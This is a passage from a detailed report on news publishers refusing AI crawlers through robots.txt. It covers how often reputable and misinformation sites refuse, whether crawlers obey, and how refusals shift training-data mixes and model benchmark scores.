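The best figures for the web as a whole count sites that mention AI crawlers, whether or not they refuse them. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) found GPTBot named on 4.5% of desktop sites in July 2025, up from 2.9% in 2024. In September 2026, 13.1% of 668,523 sites in a sample from the HTTP Archive, the project behind the Almanac, had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Because that figure covers any AI crawler and appears to include rules that let crawlers in, comparing it with the GPTBot figure does not show that refusals tripled in a year. Among the start-ups, 102 sites named an AI crawler, but only 18 refused one that collects training text.

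Some refusals come from a default setting. Cloudflare offers to manage robots.txt for site owners. Search Engine World's *Cloudflare Enters the Robots.txt Fray with a “Content Signals Policy” for AI bots* reports that Cloudflare adds a line allowing search and refusing training on the more than 3.8 million domains that use this service. Surveys miss this line if they look only for `Disallow` rules, but counting it as a refusal includes many owners who may never have thought about AI training.

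### Reputable news and misinformation

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) asked in *Is Misinformation More Open?* whether reliable and unreliable news sites treat AI crawlers differently. They took 3,369 reputable and 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff rate news sources by hand. The reputable sites had high marks for factual reporting and overall credibility. The misinformation sites had low marks for both, and the raters had labelled them as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. The researchers fetched each site's robots.txt from seven locations worldwide and looked for rules that barred any of 63 AI user agents from the whole site.

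Such a rule appeared on 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Both percentages leave out sites without a valid robots.txt, which are more common among the misinformation sites. Since a missing file allows every crawler, it makes sense to include these sites, which lowers the shares to about 58% and 7% of all working sites.

Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI user agents, and misinformation sites named 0.77. Most of that difference comes from sites that named none. Among sites that named at least one, the averages work out to about 25 for reputable sites and 6 for misinformation sites. The 15.5 figure is less reliable than the 60.0% figure, because the paper also reports that only about a quarter of reputable sites disallow more than ten agents, which is hard to reconcile with such a high average.

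The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. Using archived files, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 23% of reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share reached 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same period.

After the first year, the change came mostly from reputable sites that already refused OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and began refusing its competitors' crawlers too. Few new sites started refusing AI crawlers. From May 2024 to May 2025, the share of reputable sites that refused GPTBot went from 52.7% to 52.5%, while the share that refused ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.0%.

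Some of these changes may reflect fewer decisions than the number of sites suggests. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites withdrew the partial access they had given its crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers follow the news about AI, but a single newspaper chain could also have made the change by updating a file that all its titles share.

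#### Does popularity explain the gap?

Reputable sites are more popular on average, and popular sites may have more staff to maintain their rules. To check whether popularity alone determines how news sites set their rules, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the Tranco popularity ranks of the 1,908 reputable and 45 misinformation sites that refused a crawler. The two groups looked similar among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites but differed among less popular ones. They concluded that popularity alone does not determine the rules.

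That conclusion is probably right, but the test is weak because it compares the popularity of sites that refuse. A better test would compare the refusal rates of reputable and misinformation sites of the same rank. The researchers also inspected the most popular misinformation sites by hand. Of the 14 they could reach in the top 10,000, four limited AI crawlers and ten did not. That 29% refusal rate is three times the rate for misinformation sites overall, so popularity seems to matter somewhat, but with only 14 sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 55%.

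Misinformation sites refuse AI crawlers about as often as websites in general. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that 9.5% of the sites it examined disallowed CCBot, close to the 9.1% of misinformation sites that refuse any AI crawler. Reputable news sites refuse unusually often. They pay reporters and sell access to the reporting, which gives them a reason to refuse that most websites don't have.

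#### Refusals outside robots.txt

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is much smaller when measured by how many turn crawlers away at the server. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under an ordinary research name and then under the names of two AI crawlers, keeping everything else the same. When they used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. Under the older name Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites did.

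Of the 486 reputable sites that rejected both names, 230 also disallowed both in robots.txt, compared with only one of 56 misinformation sites. A likely explanation is that many misinformation sites use a hosting or security service that blocks such names for them, although the researchers did not test this. A quarter of the misinformation sites were closed to a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot, so the 9.1% figure makes them look more open than they are. The comparison still holds for what publishers ask of crawlers in robots.txt, which is what matters to a company that obeys it.

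The ratings also limit the result. Media Bias/Fact Check relies on its staff's judgement and mostly covers English-language sources. The researchers left out the middle of its scale, including sites with mixed records on accuracy, and counted sites as reputable only if they were rated pro-science, near the political centre or moderately to one side of it. Comparing the two ends of a scale produces a larger difference than comparing typical sites. It is not known how often partisan sites with a fair record on facts refuse AI crawlers.

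### Differences by country and type of outlet

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, compared the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries at the end of 2023. Overall, 48% of the sites refused OpenAI's crawlers and 24% refused Google's AI token. The share refusing OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Because 20% is only three sites, small differences between countries mean little, but the gap between the United States and Poland is too large to dismiss for that reason.

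Refusals also varied by type of outlet, with 57% of newspapers and magazines refusing OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of outlets that began online. A country whose leading news sites are old newspapers would therefore show more refusals than one where people mostly read outlets that began online, even if publishers in both countries held the same views.

The most recent comparison between countries covers popular sites of every kind. On October 20, 2026, Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* found that 29.3% of its American sample refused at least one training crawler, compared with 20.2% in Mexico and 13.2% in Canada. Atalaya, a small vendor, built the American sample from top `.com` domains, which include many global companies, plus government and university sites. The difference between the United States and Canada may be due as much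 to that choice of sites as to what Canadian publishers do. In all three samples, about half or more of the sites that refused training crawlers also refused an AI search crawler.

### From blocklists to allowlists

The Atlantic switched from a blocklist to an allowlist, which admits only approved crawlers, at the end of 2025, and People Inc. did the same at the start of 2026. Reuters and Time followed in May, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. In robots.txt, a simple allowlist looks like this:

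```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: bingbot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Every crawler except Googlebot and bingbot falls under the asterisk, including one that somebody launches tomorrow.

Time admits about 70 bots, including crawlers from large AI companies and social networks, as well as the automated systems that keep its own site running. Reuters admits a bot if it provides something in return, such as licence fees, traffic, help in running the site, or support for its advertising business. Its file admits bots from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI. Reuters watched bot traffic for two years before it switched, to learn which bots it could refuse without losing revenue.

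The change increased the number of user agents that People Inc. blocks from about 2,100 to more than 30,000, according to Lindsay Van Kirk, a senior vice-president there. User agents are names, and one operator can use many, so the figure does not mean that 30,000 organisations were collecting its articles. It does show that a list of known crawlers covers little of the automated traffic.

An allowlist can also shut out useful programs. Van Kirk said People Inc. briefly broke all its email syndication because it had forgotten that its partners' systems check links before publishing. Reuters told Digiday that it had seen no fall in traffic and that serving fewer bots saved almost enough to pay for its bot-blocking vendor. Those were early results, given within weeks of the change.

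Allowlists make refusals harder to count. The example above refuses GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot without naming them, so a survey that searches for their names in `Disallow` rules would miss the refusal. AnswerIndex and Mehri et al. avoid this mistake by working out which group of rules applies to each crawler. As more publishers adopt allowlists, surveys that only search for names will increasingly understate how many news sites refuse AI crawlers.

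Not every publisher is becoming stricter. At a conference in Miami, Digiday reported, an executive from one publisher said its search team had noticed growing numbers of visitors from AI products and asked colleagues not to block them. That publisher lets AI search crawlers in, sends training crawlers to a company that charges for access, and reviews the decision every quarter. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nick Thompson, however, told Digiday that traffic from AI platforms was "de minimis" and that the bots it had blocked had not been bringing in meaningful numbers of subscribers.

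## Whether AI companies obey, and how refused text still gets in

A refusal in robots.txt keeps a newspaper's text out of an AI system only if the system's operator obeys it and cannot get the text another way. The large AI companies mostly obey when they crawl for training text, but several do not promise to obey when they fetch a page to answer a user's question. Many smaller operators never read the file.

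### Tests on sites with known rules

For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues built two small websites to test which AI crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's file used an asterisk to refuse all crawlers, and the other's refused AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and logged every request from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven of them obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Applebot and CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read robots.txt but fetched pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, which puzzled the researchers because they hadn't asked ChatGPT to open the site.

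In November 2024 the researchers triggered some crawler visits themselves. ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants read robots.txt and stopped. But among the 5,000 most popular ChatGPT apps built by outside developers, the researchers found some that used a total of 23 separate crawlers to fetch web pages. Only one of those crawlers properly read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. OpenAI did not run these crawlers, although people used the apps inside ChatGPT.

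The test sites held little that anyone would want, so a company lost almost nothing by obeying their rules. The researchers also identified crawlers by their names and network addresses, so they would have missed a company that disguised its crawler.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded how bots behaved on a real Duke University website that attracts many of them, first under its usual rules and then under three stricter versions, each used for two weeks in early 2025. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, then to stay within one directory, and finally to stay off the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and bingbot.

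They calculated the percentages in the table. For the delay, the percentage is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the bans, it is the share of requests that the rules allowed. Under the full ban, a crawler could request only robots.txt, so one that fetched that file 19 times and one other page would score 95%.

| Crawler | Obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test | 30-second delay | Partial ban | Full ban |
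|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes when prompted | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Did not visit | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all bots, average compliance fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. AI training crawlers do not fit that pattern, since they complied most with the full ban, averaging 77%, compared with 56% for the delay and 35% for the partial ban. The delay is also easy to respect by accident, because a crawler that visits rarely will often wait 30 seconds anyway.

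Headless browsers, which are ordinary browsers that software runs without a visible window, scored worst. Only 1% of their requests complied with the full ban. They were the fourth most active type of bot across the university's 36 sites, and most were probably scrapers that did not identify themselves.

Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file does not name Applebot, which probably explains its 4%. The Duke file allowed Googlebot almost everywhere, but the researchers judged Applebot by the asterisk group. A publisher whose allowlist names Googlebot may therefore be letting Applebot in too, unless its file also has a rule for Applebot.

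GPTBot's 31% under the partial ban is harder to explain. The crawler may have been slow to fetch the new rules. On three other sites, Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week, although the standard advises against using a copy more than a day old. Crawlers that didn't visit a site for a week may have been counted as failing to check.

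### TollBit's counts

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, tracks bot activity on its customers' sites. Its figures look much worse than the test results. According to TollBit (2025), the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the share reached 30% in the last quarter of 2025. Publishers and trade journalists were still citing that figure in mid-2026.

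Timing explains part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues ran their prompted tests in the quarter for which TollBit found only 3.3%, so the two sources broadly agreed at the end of 2024. Training crawls on TollBit's network then fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while requests from bots that fetch pages for grounding rose by about 33%. The tests had found good behaviour mainly among large companies' training crawlers, a shrinking part of the traffic.

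The 30% is the share of bot requests that bypassed a refusal, not the share of refusals that bots ignored. If a crawler visits ten equally popular sites and four refuse it, 40% of its requests are bypasses if it ignores every refusal, and none are if it obeys them all. It could reach 100% only if every site it visited refused it.

ChatGPT-User made 42% of its fetches from sites that had refused it, according to Digiday. BuzzStream found that 40% of 100 top news sites refused ChatGPT-User, as Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reported. The 42% is therefore close to what we would expect if ChatGPT-User ignored robots.txt completely. But it comes from TollBit's customers, who are a different group of publishers, so the match could be a coincidence.

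TollBit's method can make the total too high or too low. It misses scrapers that pass for human readers, and it counts a visit against OpenAI if someone else's scraper uses the name ChatGPT-User. Kim and colleagues found signs that scrapers had falsely used the names of 18 well-known bots, though usually in very few requests. For Googlebot, they suspected 33 of 9,103 requests. The university's filters may have blocked other impostors before the researchers could count them.

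Some bypasses may also have the publisher's permission, since an AI company with a licence might fetch pages that the publisher's public robots.txt still disallows for it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* explains that TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator says about its own compliance.

TollBit has an interest in these numbers. It redirects unwanted bots to a page that requires payment, and publishers need that service more if robots.txt doesn't work. It also wants the law to require automated visitors to identify themselves. The rise from 3.3% to 30% is large enough that bypasses probably became more common, but the exact share depends on TollBit's customers and counting rules.

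TollBit found that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). The earlier figure covered all AI scrapes and was not limited to Europe, so the difference does not show that bypassing halved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. PPC Land cautions that a newer fetcher may have few bypasses simply because few sites know to disallow it. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, for example.

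### Pages fetched because a user asked

On December 9, 2025, OpenAI dropped its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt but kept the commitment for GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, PPC Land reported. OpenAI reasons that ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web automatically, because a user's action triggers each visit.

ChatGPT-User had obeyed refusals in earlier tests. During the full ban at Duke, it made about 1,100 requests, all for robots.txt. TollBit's 42% figure suggests that its behaviour changed before the documentation did. The new wording appeared about three weeks before the quarter ended, so many of the bypasses came earlier unless ChatGPT-User's traffic surged in December.

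OpenAI's argument is strongest when a user gives ChatGPT the address of a page. The user could open the same page in a browser, which does not consult robots.txt, and ChatGPT's visit puts no more load on the server than the user's would. But OpenAI's description also covers visits that ChatGPT makes because a user asked a question. If someone asks why the council is closing a swimming pool, ChatGPT chooses which newspaper to open. The user may never have heard of that newspaper, and the newspaper loses the chance to show them an advertisement.

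An AI assistant can reuse a copy of a web page fetched for one person to answer others. TollBit tested this in 2025 with a page that displayed a new code every second. Its staff asked assistants for the code and compared the answers with the server's log to tell when each assistant had fetched the page. ChatGPT reused one copy for about 30 minutes, even when a different account asked. Gemini kept a copy for about 15 minutes but did not share it between accounts. Reusing a copy saves the website some traffic, but it makes the assistant less like a browser working for one reader.

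Claude returned the same outdated code to different accounts throughout 16 days of testing. Its fetcher had read robots.txt before the first visit, as Anthropic promises, but it never fetched the page again. If the site had added a refusal on the second day, Claude might have kept using the old copy for at least two weeks. The test page did not refuse any bots, and the products may work differently now.

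Anthropic runs a popular assistant and still lets sites refuse these visits. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have chosen not to, so a publisher who wants to keep out their fetchers must block them on its server or through a network provider. In July 2026 IAB Australia, an advertising trade body, advised that robots.txt is not a reliable control for agents that fetch pages live.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

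In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' refusals. Corral, Singhal and colleagues wrote in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity first visited sites under its own name and, when blocked, appeared to change its user agent and network. They also reported that it ignored robots.txt or sometimes didn't fetch it. Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT-User, which stopped crawling when a site disallowed it. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking it.

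Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly blamed it for 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for other companies. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 of those requests a day, according to PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity*. It also suggested that Cloudflare had wanted publicity.

Perplexity also objected to the comparison with crawlers. Its *Agents or Bots* (2025) argues that AI assistants have blurred the line between a bot and a tool that serves a person's immediate needs. Perplexity says that Cloudflare's systems cannot tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper and therefore block visits that users requested. Roger Montti, who covered the dispute for Search Engine Journal, thought Perplexity made a strong case.

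If Perplexity's numbers are right, Cloudflare overstated this traffic at least sixtyfold. But Perplexity acknowledged using BrowserBase, and TollBit says that visits through such services usually look like ordinary browser visits. A newspaper that had refused Perplexity by name would not have recognised them. Even if an assistant should be free to fetch pages for its users, it should not hide who it works for, because the site then cannot decide whether to let it in.

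In the Duke test, only 20% of requests from PerplexityBot, Perplexity's declared crawler, complied with the full ban, although Perplexity has told site owners that the bot respects robots.txt. This was not a statistically significant change from before the ban. Perplexity has also said that it may still index the domain, headline and "a brief factual summary" of a page that blocks PerplexityBot.

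### Routes that a refusal does not close

Even if AI companies always obeyed crawler rules, that would not remove the copies developers already hold, such as the 2019 pages in C4. Those copies do not cover last week's council meeting, but they contain much of what makes a newspaper's archive valuable.

Text that one website refuses to a crawler may also appear on other websites. News agencies sell one report to many newspapers, and each newspaper's robots.txt covers only its own copy. Suppose ten newspapers run the report and each has a 60% chance of refusing a given crawler, which is about the share of reputable news sites that refuse at least one crawler. If they decide independently, all ten will refuse about 0.6% of the time. Newspapers in the same chain often make the same choice, so the real chance is higher, but a crawler needs only one open copy. Pirate sites can also repost an article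 without permission and leave it open to every crawler. Developers usually remove duplicates before training, but this still leaves one copy.

AI companies can also get pages from suppliers. Some scraping services fetch a page and sell the result, while others rent out browsers that a customer's software controls. TollBit (2026) found that many of these suppliers do not follow robots.txt by default. A newspaper may see an unfamiliar visitor in its log, but not the company that ordered the visit. TollBit's chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, told Digiday that AI companies have dozens of scraping tools "they can use interchangeably". Blocking can still make scraping more expensive, because scrapers have to pay for ways around it, according to publishing executives cited by Southern. This may make a licence look cheaper.

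An AI developer can also get some of the newspaper's text without visiting its site, by buying it from a reseller that copies the headlines and extracts on Google's results pages. An extract may be enough to answer a simple question, such as which pool the council is closing.

A subscriber who pastes an article into a chat gives the model the full text without a crawler. Whether the article is later used for training depends on the company's rules for using conversations. Liu and colleagues point out that pages an assistant fetches could also enter training if the company trains on its chat logs. AI browsers make it even harder for websites to distinguish AI systems from readers. Perplexity's browser, Comet, appears to request pages from the user's own computer and identifies itself as Chrome, so its requests look like those of an ordinary reader.

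### Which developers refusals bind

Refusals restrict Anthropic more than other AI companies. It promises that all three of its bots will obey them, and in both studies ClaudeBot obeyed when a site barred it completely. According to TollBit, Anthropic also honours refusals addressed to CCBot, Common Crawl's bot, so a newspaper that has blocked only CCBot may be keeping ClaudeBot out too.

OpenAI's training crawler also obeyed full bans in both studies, but the company no longer promises to obey bans when it fetches pages at a user's request. Amazon, Apple, Common Crawl and Meta obeyed in Liu and colleagues' test. Meta used the same crawler names for training and for its assistant, which makes it hard for a site to refuse only one of them. Sites cannot tell from their logs whether Google obeys rules for Google-Extended.

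ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, ignored refusals in both studies, and TollBit was still finding it on disallowed pages in 2026. Refusals also do little to stop the many small apps that never read robots.txt, or developers who buy pages from scrapers that ignore it. A large company's own crawler could obey robots.txt while the company buys text from a supplier that does not. AI companies rarely disclose enough about their suppliers for a publisher to tell whether this is happening.

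## What refusals do to the quality and balance of training data

Reliable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones, and there is fairly good evidence that refusals change the mix of sources in training data. There is little evidence so far that they lower the quality of the remaining text, and even a drop in quality might not affect models much. Experiments suggest that refusals cause models to lose some specialist knowledge but hardly any general knowledge.

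### How the mix of sources changes

For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files in 2025 from the million websites that Chrome users visit most. They found that 10.6% of the sites fully refused GPTBot, 9.1% refused ClaudeBot and 8.9% refused Google-Extended. Popular sites refused GPTBot more often, with 25.2% of the top thousand and 13.4% of the top 100,000 doing so. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites refused it, but 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops did.

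Refusals leave a developer with less text, and they also change the mix when some kinds of site refuse more often than others. Refusal rates differ widely among news outlets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti matched 3,668 outlets with their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and found that 34.2% refused GPTBot overall.

| Rating of the outlet | Share refusing GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
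| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Outlets with a mixed factual record refuse crawlers almost as rarely as those with a poor one, so the gap is not only between the two ends of the scale. The political differences are harder to interpret because an outlet's political rating may be correlated with its factual rating, and the published figures do not separate the two.

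Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at 15,200 websites. Earlier researchers had estimated the political leaning of each site's audience from the links that registered American voters shared on Twitter. Of the sites that Democrats and Republicans shared in similar proportions, 18.5% refused GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced GPTBot, sites with balanced and partisan audiences refused Common Crawl's CCBot at similar rates, 2.6% and 3.0%.

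Researchers compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a training dataset whose English text comes from Common Crawl's archive. The share of tokens from sources with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from hyperpartisan sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8% for right-wing sources and from 18.9% to 22.4% for left-wing ones.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused these changes. The comparison starts three years before the wave of refusals, and Common Crawl does not fetch the same pages each time. Still, the fall in reliable news is roughly as large as refusals could produce. If 55.4% of that text had disappeared and nothing else had changed, its share would have dropped from 0.46% to about 0.21%. However, 55.4% is the refusal rate for GPTBot, and FineWeb's text is collected by CCBot.

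Some of the paper's percentages are inconsistent. Hyperpartisan sources rise from 38.2% in 2020 to 47.2% in 2025 in the figures above, but from 27.7% to 31.0% in a later passage. The discussion section gives increases of 54.6% for left-wing and 43.5% for right-wing domains after 2022, and a decrease of 11.3% for balanced domains. If those three groups make up the whole, hyperpartisan domains must have started at about a fifth, which matches neither of the starting shares above. Different periods and different ways of rating politics may explain some of this. The denominators are also unclear. Right-wing hyperpartisan sites can hardly supply a fifth of all English web text, so 19.3% is probably their share of text from politically rated sites only. The hyperpartisan share rises in every version, but the size of the increase remains unclear.

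Removing the sites that refuse crawlers from a single dataset isolates the effect of refusals more cleanly. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this with FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset, in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They deleted every document whose site refused at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, which removed 8% of the tokens. The overall mix of topics and formats barely changed. News articles and pages about science and technology made up a slightly smaller share of the remaining documents, and personal blogs a slightly larger one.

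This dataset lost more medical text than news, although most arguments about refusals concern journalism. Among the domains that lost the most documents, medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central held about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1.4 billion for mathematics and science sites and about 1 billion for news sites.

In some countries, the sites that refuse AI training are mostly shops. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out of it. Software platforms and hosting companies set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones by default, largely through a platform for online shops. A developer who obeyed these opt-outs would lose many product descriptions but little journalism.

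### The arithmetic of uneven refusal

Suppose a dataset contains 50 billion tokens from reliable news sites and 50 billion from unreliable ones, and each group's refusals remove text at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot. The dataset would retain 44.6% of the reliable text, or 22.3 billion tokens, and 96.3% of the unreliable text, or 48.2 billion. Reliable text would fall from 50% of the total to about 32%.

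More generally, if reliable text starts with a share *r*, and reliable and unreliable sites refuse at rates *a* and *b*, the new share is

*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)].

With *a* = 0.554 and *b* = 0.037, the ratio of reliable to unreliable text falls to 46% of its original value, whatever that value was. The change in the share of text that is reliable depends heavily on the initial share.

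| Reliable share before refusals | Reliable share after refusals |
|---|---|
| 99% | 97.9% |
| 90% | 80.7% |
| 50% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 4.9% |

If a developer had already excluded nearly all unreliable news, the reliable share would hardly change, but the unreliable share would double from about 1% to 2%.

Real datasets differ from this example because news is a small part of them. Removing the 0.46% of FineWeb that came from highly factual outlets in 2020 would have little effect on the total. The refusal rates also count outlets rather than text, and they don't account for licences.

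Copies of pages collected before the refusals reduce the effect most. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, most of them taken before any site refused an AI crawler. If half the text in the example above had been collected before the refusals and stayed in the dataset, the reliable share would fall to 42% instead of 32%. As developers add newer snapshots, the old copies will make up less of the total.

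### Whether the remaining text is worse

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no sign that refusals had lowered the educational quality of web text, although they had expected this might happen. They drew 10,000 snippets from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them from 0 to 5 with the classifier that selects text for FineWeb-Edu. An average of 8.3% of the text reached the threshold of 3 before 2022, compared with 9.7% since then.

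This happened even though many of the sites that used to supply educational text now refuse Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in samples of FineWeb-Edu from before 2024, more than 20% of the tokens came from domains that by August 2025 barred CCBot from those pages. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, which refuse more often than others. That probably helps explain why their figure is so much higher than the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed, even though Fan and colleagues counted refusals of more crawlers.

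The two findings are compatible because a crawler that cannot fetch one page can fetch another. Common Crawl collects roughly the same number of pages as before, and the replacements may score just as well. The comparison is also a poor test of refusals because it divides the data at 2022, and most news sites that refuse crawlers began doing so in the second half of 2023. Refusals could have removed some educational text while other causes increased the total. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that refusals have already caused a general collapse in quality.

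The classifier's educational score measures how useful a text looks for teaching. A plain, accurate report of a council's vote to close a swimming pool may score lower than a confident but mistaken explanation of how pools work. The score therefore provides little evidence about whether refusals remove accurate reporting.

Other classifiers have biases too. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored pages from one Common Crawl snapshot with ten classifiers. The DCLM project's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a classifier from another project scored English sites higher. *Gaperon* (2025) warns that the DCLM classifier also tends to give high scores to copies of benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. A dataset may therefore score higher on that measure partly because it contains more benchmark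 answers.

Ostendorff's results give one reason to take refusals by good sites seriously. Depending on the classifier, between 43% and 62% of the variation in page scores was between sites, and the rest was between pages on the same site. A site with a few good pages therefore tends to have more, so when it refuses crawlers, the developer loses a lot of better-than-average text.

### Models trained with and without refused sites

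Fan and colleagues use the term "data compliance gap" for the performance that models lose when developers obey refusals. The gap is the score of a model trained on all the text minus the score of an otherwise identical model trained only on text from sites that do not refuse. A positive gap means that obeying refusals makes the model worse.

To measure the effect of refusals, researchers trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The first learned from the full FineWeb-Edu dataset, and the second from a version without the sites that refused crawlers. For the third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those publishers refused, which cut the permitted text by about another 4%.

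| Test (percentage correct) | All sites | Without refusing sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Questions about New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

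The gap on general knowledge was close to zero. The model trained on data that respected refusals scored slightly higher, but only because of Winogrande. Without that test, it scored about 0.3 points lower, which is just as negligible.

These tests could have missed a real loss, because the models were too weak for some of them. Two models that are mostly guessing will get similar scores whatever text they were trained on. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, where each question has four options, and 50% on Winogrande. On another test, with five options, both models scored within a point of the 20% expected from guessing.

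The gap was more visible on parts of Pinocchio, a set of factual questions. The model trained without text from sites that refuse crawlers did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements that people had written to mislead AI systems. Fan and colleagues suspect that scientific and medical sites supply many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They did not test either explanation directly.

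#### Medicine

Among specialist fields, medicine showed the clearest loss from refusals. Fan and colleagues took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without refused text from one field. Adding refused medical text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public-health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding refused news articles changed the score on a test about Reuters stories from 65.1 to 64.6, and adding refused mathematics and science text left the score on a science test at 90.0.

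In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the medical text changed the same two scores by −0.4 and +0.6. The longer run deserves more weight because it is closer to how companies train, but gains of about two points in a single run need repeating. A medical gap is at least plausible, given how much medical text the refusals removed.

#### Why removing the news made so little difference

Removing the news publishers did not lower scores, even on questions about politics and about facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think other sites had republished the articles or reported the same facts. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with text from the New York Times. Without the sites that refuse crawlers, the share was 0.267%, about three-quarters as high. Some of these documents were blogs that had copied whole articles, and others only quoted a passage.

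Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles, with help from the AI model DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on all sites got 28.9% right, and the model trained without refusing sites got 27.5%. The researchers describe this as a loss of specific knowledge, but the difference is 14 questions on a test where guessing gives 25%, so it could easily be chance. Refusals also benefited the newspaper, because the model trained without refusing sites reproduced slightly shorter stretches of an article when given its opening.

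The experiment probably understates the total effect of refusals because FineWeb-Edu comes from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt when it visits a site. Articles that a newspaper published after it refused CCBot were missing from both versions of the dataset. Fan and colleagues measured what a developer loses by deleting old copies from sites that refuse now, but could not measure the loss of pages that Common Crawl never collected. Lawenda found a similar gap in Slovakia, where lists of sites from Common Crawl missed about a third of the opt-outs because they left out sites that block its crawler.

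### Larger models

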